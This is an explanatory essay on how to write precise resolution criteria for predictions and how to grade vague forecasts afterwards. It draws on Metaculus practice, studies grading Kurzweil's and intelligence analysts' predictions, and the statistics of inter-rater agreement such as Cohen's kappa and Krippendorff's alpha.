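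Small changes in wording can also affect forecasts. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* reports that slightly rephrasing a question has changed people's numerical answers by 4 to 15%. A model that gave its probability before the author rewrote the test might have given a different one for the new wording.

The developer can have its headquarters anywhere, but the decision must apply in at least one EU country. The period runs from the start of 1 January to the end of 31 December 2027, Brussels time. If a question names no time zone, Metaculus uses Coordinated Universal Time, which would move both ends of this period by an hour.

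A test needs a start date as well as a deadline. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. It later learned that Facebook had done so before the question opened, and had to resolve the question as ambiguous. In the regulators test, the date that counts is the day the authority adopts its decision. The judge may use evidence published up to 31 January 2028, which avoids the argument that traders had over Strategy's bitcoin sale.

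**The source.** Metaculus assumes that a question is about what is true, rather than what a particular source will publish, unless the author says otherwise. The prediction is about what regulators do, so the main source is the authority's published decision. If that is unavailable, the judge may use matching reports from any two of Reuters, the Associated Press and the *Financial Times*. The author also has to say what happens if a source disappears. Metaculus's administrators try to replace a defunct source with a "functional equivalent" unless the question forbids it, and the judge in the regulators test may do the same.

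The checklist advises against criteria that depend on someone using particular words, unless they are formal or well-defined terms. One of its examples of a poor question is when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. A public figure under pressure may choose vaguer language, and forecasters then argue about whether the statement counts. For the same reason, the regulators test should not depend on an official calling an action "serious". A binding decision is a formal legal act, so it avoids most of this problem.

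With these choices made, the author can write the test:

> The claim is true if the European Commission or a public authority of an EU member state adopts a qualifying decision between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (Brussels time). To qualify, the decision must be binding, concern how a listed developer builds or offers AI, and either fine that developer at least €10 million or order it to withdraw, suspend or change an AI product in at least one EU country. Otherwise the claim is false.

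### Borderline cases and annulment

Metaculus advises authors to imagine cases that would only just count, or only just fail to count, and to say in advance how the question should resolve. For the regulators test, the author might write this list:

| What happens in 2027 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes a €200 million fine but has not adopted it by the deadline | False | A proposal is not binding |
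| An authority imposes a €50 million fine, and a court cancels it in March 2028 | True | The claim is about what regulators do, not whether their decisions survive |
| A developer withdraws a chatbot after an informal letter from a regulator | False | The regulator adopted no decision |
| An authority fines Google €1 billion over its advertising business | False | The decision does not concern AI |
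| Two authorities each fine the same developer €6 million | False | Neither decision reaches €10 million |
| One country orders a developer to suspend a chatbot, and lifts the order three days later | True | The test sets no minimum length for an order |

The last verdict may look wrong to the author, because most people would hardly call three days without a chatbot in one small country serious action. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for writers of technical forecasting questions, lists "spurious resolutions" among the ways a question can fail to capture what its author meant. Writing the list of verdicts in advance lets the author find such a case and add a minimum of, say, 30 days. A judge who added that minimum in 2028 would be changing the test after seeing whom the change would hurt.

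The author also has to say when the judge should annul the claim, for example if an authority confirms that a decision exists but keeps it secret, so that nobody can find out the size of the fine. If the judge looks in the named places and finds no decision, the verdict should be false. Metaculus warns against questions with no clear way to resolve No, where the only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment. Forecasters receive no score for an annulled question, so they could safely give such a question a very high probability, whatever they believed.

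Even a careful author will miss some cases, and a long list takes time to write and apply. Metaculus generally rejects a question if it expects an administrator to need more than about 15 minutes to resolve it. *Systematizing epistemics*, a discussion of how to resolve forecasts, describes an alternative in which the author states general principles at the start and gives somebody a procedure for deciding the details as they come up. This makes sense for a prediction about 2050, since nobody knows which companies or regulators will exist by then. For a prediction about next year, the author can foresee most of the details and write them down, so forecasters don't have to guess what a future judge will think is serious.

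### Two reasonable tests with opposite verdicts

Another careful author could have written a different test for the same sentence. To "take legal action" against somebody usually means to start a case, not to win it, so this author might call the claim true if the Commission or a national authority formally opens proceedings against a listed developer over its AI during 2027. We can call the first author's version the decision test and this one the proceedings test.

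Suppose that in March 2027 the Commission opens formal proceedings against one of the listed developers over the safety of its newest model. The developer postpones the model's European launch by five months while it answers the Commission's questions. On 31 December the Commission is still considering the case, and no other authority has acted against a listed developer. The claim is true under the proceedings test and false under the decision test. Both tests pass the clairvoyance test, and any two judges applying the same one should agree.

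The decision test leaves out the five-month delay, which probably cost the developer far more than a €10 million fine would have. It also makes the verdict depend on how quickly officials finish a case. Bosse and colleagues noticed this problem in questions their AI agents wrote. When a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always No, because such institutions work slowly. A full year gives regulators more time, but many cases could still run past the deadline.

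The proceedings test leaves out most of what "serious" means, because it would count a case that the Commission opened in November and dropped in December without affecting anybody.

The decision test is not always stricter than the proceedings test. If a national authority had opened a case in 2026 and ended it in 2027 with a €500 million fine, the claim would be true under the decision test and false under the proceedings test. An author who wants a demanding test therefore can't just choose the stricter one in advance, because which test is harder to satisfy depends on what happens.

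Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says that people care about "macro" questions but a judge can rigorously resolve only "micro" ones. He proposes using a cluster of small questions to address a large one. To address whether the United States will decline as a world power, Metaculus similarly suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will exceed 200% of GDP.

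For the prediction about regulators, the author could ask the model for separate probabilities of new proceedings, a large fine and an order to change a product. If it answered 85%, 20% and 10%, readers would learn much more than they did from "serious action". The author has to ask before the events, because a single probability for the original sentence can't be applied later to any one of these outcomes. To judge the original sentence as well, the author must also decide in advance how to combine the results of the three tests.

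Readers may still confuse a precise test with the broader claim behind it. In another session of the same course, Tetlock recalled a question about whether Swiss or French medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views took it to be about whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. Investigators did find polonium, but this did not prove Israel was responsible, because the polonium could have got there in other ways. Metaculus's checklist tells authors to avoid headlines that are stronger or weaker than the resolution criteria. If a researcher reported the result of the proceedings test as "Model correctly predicted serious action", many readers would assume a regulator had punished somebody.

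### Letting AI agents write the questions

AI agents can now carry out much of this procedure. Bosse and colleagues began with 2,500 "seeds", pieces of text meant to suggest topics. 2,000 came from news articles and 500 from revenue forecasts for large American companies. One agent searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions for each seed. Another agent added definitions, dates and sources, which produced 14,073 draft questions.

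The second agent's instructions recommended replacing a broad event with one specific sign of it. For example, the agent could ask whether China or Taiwan will fire more than 10 missiles at the other within 24 hours, rather than whether they will go to war. It also had to avoid sources that might never exist, such as a hoped-for consultancy report on global AI investment.

The researchers told the agent that faithfulness to the original question was desirable but less important than quality, and that it should be willing to change numerical thresholds to make the outcome more uncertain. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where a question with an obvious answer is of little use, but it would be a mistake when judging somebody else's prediction. If someone writing the regulators test raised the minimum fine from €10 million to €500 million to make the outcome more uncertain, the model would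 be scored on a prediction it had not made.

Other agents then checked each draft. One assessed whether more research and better judgment would improve the forecast. Another looked for ambiguity, including undefined terms, missing time zones, unclear cutoffs and loopholes. It also estimated whether ten people who read the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome. A third tried to open the source and judged whether an AI system could resolve the question.

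The researchers kept a draft only if it received the top grade, "great", for both quality and ambiguity, and "very certainly yes" for resolvability, which meant a chance of success above 95%. After they also removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, or about 11% of the drafts. Even a draft graded "good" on ambiguity failed, although that grade meant that its flaws were minor and would probably not lead to reasonable disagreement. The selection also favoured events with an accessible source that would report the outcome by the end of December 2025.

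Outside forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions. They rejected 25 (16.8%) as trivial or uninteresting and 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and accepted the rest. The paper reports 122 accepted questions (75.2%), but the three groups would then add up to 159. The correct number is almost certainly 112, which fits both the total and the percentage.

The researchers also estimated what share of their questions would need to be annulled. The expert who resolved 100 of them by hand annulled three. Before looking at this result, the researchers treated every annulment rate as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one annulled and one sound question to the sample. This gives an estimate of (3 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

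Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a summary by FutureSearch, the company that built the system, attributes this to "ambiguity or other issues". The agents' questions may well be better, but the sample does not establish this because the interval just includes 8%. The comparison also favours the agents because all their questions ended within about three months, while some Metaculus questions are about events more than ten years away, which leaves more time for a source to disappear or an assumption to fail.

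The expert annulled three questions, all because of missing data rather than unclear wording. This is encouraging, but the annulment rate doesn't measure how many questions are ambiguous, because an unclear word causes trouble only when events fall between its possible meanings. If European regulators did nothing about AI in 2027, every judge would call even the original prediction false, and its vagueness wouldn't affect the annulment rate. This may partly explain why the outside forecasters found serious flaws in 8.1% of the questions they rated, although both samples are small.

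The low annulment rate, like the dispute rates on forecasting platforms, does not carry over to predictions in ordinary prose. The system could choose its own topics, rewrite its questions and discard almost nine in ten drafts, but someone assessing a model's essay has to judge the sentences the model wrote. A judge could copy the agents and score only the clearest predictions, but a model could then avoid being marked wrong by writing vaguely whenever it was unsure.

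## Grading claims that were made without a test

Most predictions are made without a test, and often nobody thinks of grading them until the outcome is known. The grader then has to supply the missing definitions while knowing which ones would make the author right. In 1999 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009 and 2019 as if a narrator were reporting from those years. Several people have since graded its predictions for 2009, and their scores range from 30% to 94% correct.

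### One set of predictions, four totals

Kurzweil has published two counts of how his own predictions turned out. One, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, covers 108 predictions. He called 89 "entirely correct" by the end of 2009 and 13 "essentially correct", because they came true within a few years. Of the other six, he called three partially correct, said two were ten years off and called one "just wrong". The other count, in his 2010 *How My Predictions Are Faring*, covers 147 predictions. King (2011), in *Kurzweil Takes on His Critics*, quotes the results as 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

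Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, was not satisfied with the ratings he could find, so he recruited volunteers from two internet forums. He split Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the whole list in a different random order. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. They rated each statement as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. They could stop when they liked, and one person rated ten statements while another rated all 172.

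The nine volunteers gave 531 ratings, about three per statement. Of these, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. One volunteer rated every statement and supplied almost a third of the ratings, so Armstrong also averaged the nine volunteers' individual percentages, which made very little difference. A separate group on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for helping, rated the statements much more harshly.

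| Graders | Number of items | Share counted as correct | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, shorter list | 108 | 94% | Entirely or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, longer list | 147 | 86% | Entirely or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | True or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% (57% false or weakly false) | True or weakly true |

The choice of statements can't explain the gap between the two groups of volunteers, because the Youtopia group covered all but one of the 172. Armstrong gave that group the same instructions, except that he didn't tell them to follow the random order or to judge each statement without regard to its neighbours. A Youtopia grader who had just rejected one statement may therefore have been more likely to reject the next. The Youtopia volunteers could also see each other's ratings, because anyone who disagreed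 had to add a second opinion beside the first. They may also have been stricter people to begin with.

A software engineer who graded a different list got an even lower figure, accepting 4 of 59 predictions (7%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the others. The list came from Wikipedia's summaries of predictions from several books, with dates from 1985 to 2019, and the engineer counted a prediction as false if any part of it failed. One prediction was that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. It was counted as false because only the book-sized computers had arrived.

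### Why the graders disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from how each grader divided the text into items. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and in the next sentence that local roads "are still predominantly conventional". One of Armstrong's graders marked the first sentence false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil one success in two. But the second sentence may only clarify the first, in which case he made one prediction and got it wrong.

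Several statements can depend on one event. If a forecaster predicts a technology and makes three statements about how people will use it, all four fail if the technology never appears. A grader who splits them counts four failures, and one who groups them counts one. Splitting predictions into more statements can therefore raise or lower a score. Kurzweil's score for his own predictions fell from 94% to 86% when his list grew by 39 items, because he counted only 25 more successes. He may also have changed his grades for some of the original items.

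Graders need a rule for predictions with several parts. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong graded ten predictions himself and found five true to some extent. A reader who reviewed his grades put the share at 10–20%. The reader said Armstrong had counted a prediction as weakly true if most of it held, while the reader wanted every part to be basically right.

Words for quantity cause as much trouble as compound items. Kurzweil predicted that displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes, and he counts this as correct because some such systems existed. Long Now, a foundation that hosts long-term bets, quotes his defence that the prediction did not say such displays would be "the majority, or even common". That is literally true, but pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so if the prediction requires only a few users, it was close to true when he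 published it. Even a charitable grader should choose a reading that was not already satisfied when the prediction was made.

Kurzweil also defended predictions that did contain the word "commonly". One commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil called a thing "common" once anyone could buy it, regardless of its price or how few people had it. The commenter would use the word only for things people aren't surprised to see. The two could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same sales figures.

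Grace periods explain only part of the gap. Without the predictions that came true a few years late, Kurzweil's scores would fall from 94% to 82% and from 86% to 78%, still far above the volunteers' totals. Armstrong also gave the volunteers a grace period, telling them to accept anything true by 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format.

A larger difference is probably in how charitably the predictions were read. Armstrong told the graders to give no "benefit of the doubt" for ambiguity, and to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. His example of the danger was "Two mighty towers will fall". After September 2001 this looks like a prediction of the attacks on New York, but nobody could have used it to foresee them. The rule is good for deciding whether a forecaster was useful, but it is demanding because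 it counts every unclear sentence against the author. Kurzweil went to the other extreme and read his sentences in light of what he knew he had meant.

Finally, some graders may not have known the facts. Kurzweil says his critics picked out the failures, misunderstood what he meant, and didn't know what had happened. A volunteer who has never come across a product may well assume that it doesn't exist, and an inventor who works with prototypes every day may overestimate how many people use them. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested showing the graders Kurzweil's argument for each prediction and seeing how many change their ratings. Graders who learn of an unfamiliar product should change their ratings, but those who only disagree about what "common" means have no reason to. Because Armstrong's scale recorded only a verdict, the ratings don't show how much of the gap each cause explains.

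### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. They were to judge whether each statement was true in 2019, with no grace period, and to ignore the pandemic, which had just moved classes and meetings online much as Kurzweil had described. The technology news site Slashdot reported that 12% of the ratings were true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false. So 12% of the ratings were favourable if only "true" counts, and 24% if "weakly true" counts as well.

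With more graders per statement, Armstrong could measure how much they disagreed. He numbered the ratings from 1 to 5 and calculated the standard deviation for each statement, which is 0 if everybody gives the same rating and 2 if half say true and half say false. The average was 0.97, and the highest was 1.7, which is close to an even split between the extremes. Armstrong suspected that the graders of that statement interpreted "everywhere" and "rarely an issue" differently. Graders agreed completely on five statements, all of which they called false. Slashdot's examples of failed predictions include a "fully convincing" virtual environment that people could touch, which did not exist in 2019 under any reasonable definition.

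These totals are shares of ratings, which readers can mistake for shares of predictions. The same software engineer averaged the ratings for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 averages, or about 3%, rounded to "true", compared with 12% of the individual ratings. Averaging also reduced the share of clear failures, since 52% of the ratings were "false" but only 32 statements, or 30%, had an average that rounded to "false" (4.5 or more). If half the graders call a statement true and half call it false, its average is "cannot decide", a rating none of them gave. Publishing the ratings for each statement, as Armstrong did, is better because readers can see which predictions had broad support and which divided the graders.

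### Separating the forecast from the outcome

Armstrong's volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading, and each interpreted the sentence and checked the facts in one step. Lehner and colleagues divided the work among people who did not see each other's answers. Of the fourteen documents they used, nine came from Stratfor, a private intelligence company, three from the military publisher Jane's, and two from the US intelligence agencies.

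The researchers first extracted every event that a document forecast unconditionally, keeping the original wording even when it was vague. Readers of the document then estimated the probability that the wording conveyed for each event, regardless of their own beliefs. Three experienced analysts and policy professionals read all fourteen documents, and three more people read the two government ones. The researchers averaged their estimates. Separate raters, who saw neither the documents nor the probabilities, then researched each event and rated it on a five-point scale from true to false, with "I don't know" in the middle. Finally, the researchers compared the probabilities with the outcomes as they would for any numerical forecast.

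The readers agreed fairly well about the probabilities. For the 201 events to which all three main readers gave a number, the correlation between them was 0.70, where 1 would be complete agreement. Some readers took the same prose to be more confident than others did, and the readers' average probabilities ranged from 62% to 71%.

The outcomes were harder to grade. One of the US documents forecast that outside actors would not be a "major driver" of violence in Iraq. Two readers interpreted this as a probability of 80% and 85%, and the third gave no number. One rater judged the statement false and the other didn't know. The researchers accepted a definite answer if nobody contradicted it, so they counted the forecast as a bad miss based on one rater's idea of "major". Here too, the forecast was imperfectly hidden from the rater, because the word "not" hinted at which way it went.

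Since their raters agreed on only 79% of the events that both had judged, Lehner and colleagues estimated how much rater error had distorted the results. Suppose each rater is right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.79

This puts a at about 0.88. One rater's verdict is then 88% likely to be right, and a verdict that two raters agree on is about 98% likely to be right. The researchers used such figures to correct their totals. The documents had presented 51 events as about 90% likely. The raters found that 80% of these had happened, and the correction raised this to 84%. The researchers concluded that rater error made surprisingly little difference.

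The calculation works for mistakes about facts, which different people may well make independently, but less well for ambiguous wording. If "major driver" has two reasonable meanings, two raters can choose the same one for the same reason, even if the author meant the other. The formula would still treat their shared answer as nearly certain. And if the wording permits both answers, two raters can disagree without either being mistaken.

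Another worry is hindsight. Readers who know that an event happened may take "a fair chance" to mean 70%, and those who know that it didn't may take it to mean 30%, which would make the forecaster look better. Readers gave their probabilities years after the events for eleven of the documents, and at the start of the forecast period for three Stratfor forecasts. The older Stratfor forecasts looked less accurate than the new ones, which is the opposite of what hindsight would produce. The average probability for events that happened was 15 percentage points higher than for events that didn't in the older forecasts, and 37 points higher in the new ones. This is reassuring, although the forecasts covered different years, and some years may have been easier to predict. The comparison also tests only how readers understood the probabilities. The raters always worked after the events, so hindsight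 could still have affected what they took "major driver" to mean.

### Forecasts that the graders left out

Lehner and colleagues gave no verdict on 50 of their 237 events. Leaving out such cases makes grading easier, but it can also change the result. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined reports that fifteen analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. These analysts attached numbers to many of their forecasts in the internal drafts, so nobody had to infer probabilities from the prose. The researchers still discarded a good deal:

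| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts left after removing teams' forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

The remaining forecasts were very good, with an average Brier score of 0.074, against 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%. Two outside experts judged the outcomes. They worked on separate sets, apart from 50 forecasts that both judged, and they agreed on 90% of those.

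The 381 forecasts without a clear outcome are the most important omission. Mandel and Barnes say that most were too imprecise and that the evidence pointed both ways. Many probably came partly true, so leaving them out removes the partial successes and keeps the clear hits and misses. When the researchers gave these forecasts outcomes of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the balance of evidence, the average score rose to 0.090. The ambiguous forecasts must therefore have averaged about 0.15, roughly twice as bad as the clear ones. In a separate test, the researchers restored forecasts that had no number, treated words such as "could" and "might" as 50%, and got an average score of 0.097.

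Mandel and Barnes conclude that their selection of cases does not explain the good results. The tests support this only if intermediate outcomes are the right way to treat ambiguity. An outcome of 0.5 can never produce a large error. A forecast of 90% scores 0.16 against it, but would score 0.81 if a strict judge called the event false. If all 381 ambiguous forecasts had stated 90% and a strict judge had called every one of them false, the average for the larger set would be 0.22, barely better than always saying 50%. If a charitable judge had called them all true, the average would be 0.06. The real forecasts would not all fall on one side, so the true range must be narrower, but it could still be much wider than the published tests suggest.

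### Grading three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether people who predicted technology decades ahead had usually been wrong. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and left out their fiction. Arb marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous or near miss".

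Karnofsky's percentages leave the ambiguous predictions out. His counts also allow a strict total, which treats them all as wrong, and a charitable total, which treats them all as right:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Strict total | Karnofsky's figure | Charitable total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 35% | 44% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 40% | 47% | 54% |
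| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 28% | 32% | 39% |

Heinlein comes last in all three totals. Clarke scores higher than Asimov on the strict total and on Karnofsky's, but Asimov scores higher on the charitable one, so these grades don't settle which of the two was more accurate. The totals also depend on how ambitious the predictions were. Arb rated their difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Among Heinlein's predictions with a clear verdict, 1 of the 17 at level 4 or 5 was correct, compared with 18 of the 43 easier ones.

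Arb offered $5 for every cell of its spreadsheet that a critic persuaded it to change. One reader challenged its decision to mark as incorrect Heinlein's 1949 promise that space travel would come "much sooner" than in fifty years. The reader objected that Heinlein was writing eight years before the first satellite, and that people travelled in space long before 1999. The person who had collected the data replied that Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people, because the sentence follows a scene in which a couple discuss visiting an elderly aunt on the Moon. The reader later found a copy of the book and agreed that the context favoured Arb's reading, though a literal one was still possible.

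Nobody disputed the history of space travel, but the grader needed the preceding page to judge the claim. The charitable verdict would have looked obvious in a spreadsheet that held only the sentence. The same reader did persuade Arb to change another verdict. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb had marked this as correct because of autopilots and a US Air Force command aircraft. Arb changed the verdict to ambiguous and paid $10, though the reader still thought the prediction was a complete miss.

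Arb's work took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts. Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, reported promising early results from using language models for part of the remaining work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked OpenAI's models to extract and score the predictions about technology in a newspaper article by Asimov. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The reasoning model o1 varied less, finding between 12 and 17.

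In the run that Spicer describes as representative, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb did. Spicer thinks the model missed two because they concerned birth rates, which it may not have counted as technology, and two more because it merged them with other predictions about space. The 7 in 10 result slightly overstates how well the model agrees with Arb, since Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring its verdicts closer to Arb's, and the sample is very small. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably give steadier results, but the person who asks for the grading would still have to decide whether a space station and a return to the Moon are one prediction or two.

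### A grading protocol

Someone grading a language model's essay, or a book like Kurzweil's, can avoid many of these problems by doing the work in a fixed order and giving different parts to different people.

1. **Fix the list of items before anyone researches the outcomes.** Two people divide the text separately, compare their lists and agree on one. They keep the original wording, mark the items that depend on others, and set the deadline and any grace period. If they leave out an item because it is too vague, they record that too, so that readers can see how much of the text has no grade.

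2. **Write down the readings.** Somebody who has the whole text writes a strict and a charitable reading for each item, in terms that a researcher can check. Neither reading should have been true already when the author wrote the claim. Ideally this person doesn't know the outcomes. Lehner and colleagues recommend including some readers who are uninformed about the subject, for much the same reason. If the author gave no numerical probability, several readers infer one from the text at this stage.

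3. **Hide the author and the probability from the graders.** The graders receive neutral questions about what happened. They should not learn whether the author expected the event, since a grader who sees "90% likely" next to a doubtful case may be tempted to help the forecaster or to catch them out. A famous sentence may still give its author away. The person who wrote the readings has already used the surrounding text, so the graders don't need it.

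4. **Use at least two graders, working alone.** Each grader should research every item, or else a random selection, and should not see anyone else's answers. They record what they found and where they found it, along with anything they could not establish. Comparing their answers shows how far they agree, for which there are better measures than a simple percentage, such as Cohen's kappa.

5. **Apply each reading to the facts.** The grader's record for the prediction that AI would "replace" a publisher's translators might look like this:

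| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts found by grader A | The publisher dismissed 36 of 40 translators; AI drafts every translation |
| Facts found by grader B | The same, and the remaining four correct every draft |
| Strict reading | No translators remain: false |
| Charitable reading | AI does most of the translating: true |

Grader B found something that grader A missed, but it changes neither verdict. If grader B had found 20 translators still at work, the graders would have disagreed about a fact, and they could have settled it by checking the publisher's records.

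6. **Report both totals.** Suppose the essay contains 40 predictions, and the graders can establish the facts for 35 of them. If 14 are true on the strict reading and 23 on the charitable one, the report should give 14 and 23 out of 35 and list the other five separately. The nine predictions between the two totals are the ones whose verdicts depend on wording. The grader should publish them in full with both readings, so that someone who knows the context can object, as Arb's reader did.

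## Measuring how far judges agree

When two graders have worked through the same list of claims alone, someone has to turn their verdicts into a measure of inter-rater reliability, which is how far judges working separately reach the same verdicts on the same claims. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of claims on which they gave the same verdict. Suppose Ruth and Daniel, who disagreed about the translators, each judge another 100 predictions:

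| Mixed set | Daniel: yes | Daniel: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: yes | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Ruth: no | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 25 + 60 = 85 predictions, or 85%. But they would also agree on many predictions if they answered at random. If Ruth said yes 35% of the time and Daniel 30% of the time that way, they would both say yes on 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5% of the predictions and both say no on 0.65 × 0.70 = 45.5%, for a total of 56% agreement by chance.

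### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for two judges:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Ruth and Daniel, kappa is (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.66, so they reached about two-thirds of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

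Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula for two or more judges, but counts pairs of judges who agree. If two of three judges say yes and one says no, one of the three pairs agrees. Observed agreement is the average share of agreeing pairs across all claims. If a share q of all the judges' pooled verdicts are yes, chance agreement is q² + (1 − q)².

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

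alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Ruth and Daniel gave 200 verdicts between them, 65 yes and 135 no. Two verdicts drawn at random from that pool would differ with probability 2 × 65 × 135 / (200 × 199) = 0.441. The judges actually disagreed on 15% of the claims, so alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.441 = 0.66. With two judges and no missing verdicts, alpha and kappa are usually almost the same. Alpha is more useful when there are more judges or some verdicts are missing.

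| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two judges, both judging every claim | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more judges, all judging every claim | Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Some verdicts missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered scale, such as false to true in five steps | Weighted kappa for two judges, the ordered form of alpha for any number |

Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested the advice on missing verdicts by simulation, deleting half of the verdicts at random. Fleiss's kappa, which can use only the claims that every judge has judged, was wrong by about a quarter, while alpha was wrong by less than 1%. Alpha works when the gaps are accidental, for example because each judge received a random part of the list. If judges skip the claims they find hard, the remaining claims are easier, and alpha will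 also be too high.

Ordered scales need their own agreement measures because "true" and "weakly true" are closer together than "true" and "false". Weighted kappa and the ordered form of alpha give more weight to disagreements between ratings that are further apart. In an extreme example from Zapf and colleagues, four pathologists used a ten-level scale to rate how fast the cells in 50 tumour samples were multiplying. They agreed exactly on only 10% of the samples. Alpha was 0.20 when the researchers treated the levels as unrelated labels and 0.81 when they took the order into account.

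### When most predictions resolve No

Ruth and Daniel now judge 100 bolder predictions, and few of them have come true:

| Mostly-No set | Daniel: yes | Daniel: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: yes | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Ruth: no | 5 | 83 | 88 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They again agree on 85 and disagree on 15. But chance agreement is now 0.12 × 0.07 + 0.88 × 0.93 = 0.827, because two people who both usually say no will usually agree by chance. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.827) / (1 − 0.827), or about 0.13.

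Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it comes partly from the mix of true and false claims rather than from the judges. If two judges each give the right verdict 90% of the time, whatever the claim, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of any set of claims. Their kappa will be 0.64 if half of the claims are true but 0.25 if 5% are, although the judges are equally accurate in both cases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the problem tends to appear when one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. Many sets of forecasting questions exceed that level, including the one that Bosse and colleagues' agents wrote, in which about 71% of questions resolved No.

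The low figure is still informative. In the mostly-No set, at least one judge said yes to 17 predictions, but both said yes to only two, so Ruth and Daniel would give very different lists of which bold predictions came true. If only 5% of the claims were true, even the imaginary judges with 90% accuracy would be wrong about two-thirds of the time when they said yes.

So it helps to publish the full table and the agreement for each verdict separately. For yes, this is twice the number of shared yeses divided by the two judges' combined total of yeses. In the mostly-No set it is 4 / 19, or 21%.

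| Measure | Mixed set | Mostly-No set |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Agreement on yes | 77% | 21% |
| Agreement on no | 89% | 92% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that depends less on how common each verdict is. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes verdicts. In the mostly-No set q is 0.095, so chance agreement is only 0.17. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 for lopsided data. AC1 summarizes overall agreement reasonably well, but it would be misleading on its own here because it rises from 0.73 to 0.82 while agreement on yes falls sharply.

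A real study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), had an even lower kappa. Three experts checked annotations that were nearly all correct, and they agreed 92.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.067. The paper therefore adds a "prevalence- and bias-adjusted" kappa and correctly concludes that disagreements were rare. But with two possible verdicts, the adjusted figure is just twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, so it can't show whether the experts would pick out the same errors.

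Researchers often call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial", using labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Zapf and colleagues warn against such general cutoffs because kappa depends strongly on how common each verdict is. The labels also don't apply to AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports one set of psychiatric diagnoses that scored 0.565 on kappa, which is "moderate", and 0.757 on AC1, which would be "substantial".

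### Counting "cannot be decided"

Judges sometimes conclude that a claim cannot be decided, and dropping those claims can make agreement look much higher than it is. Suppose that on another 100 predictions Ruth and Daniel both say yes on 20, both say no on 50, and both say "cannot be decided" on 6. On 4 predictions, one says yes and the other no. On the remaining 20, one says yes or no and the other says "cannot be decided".

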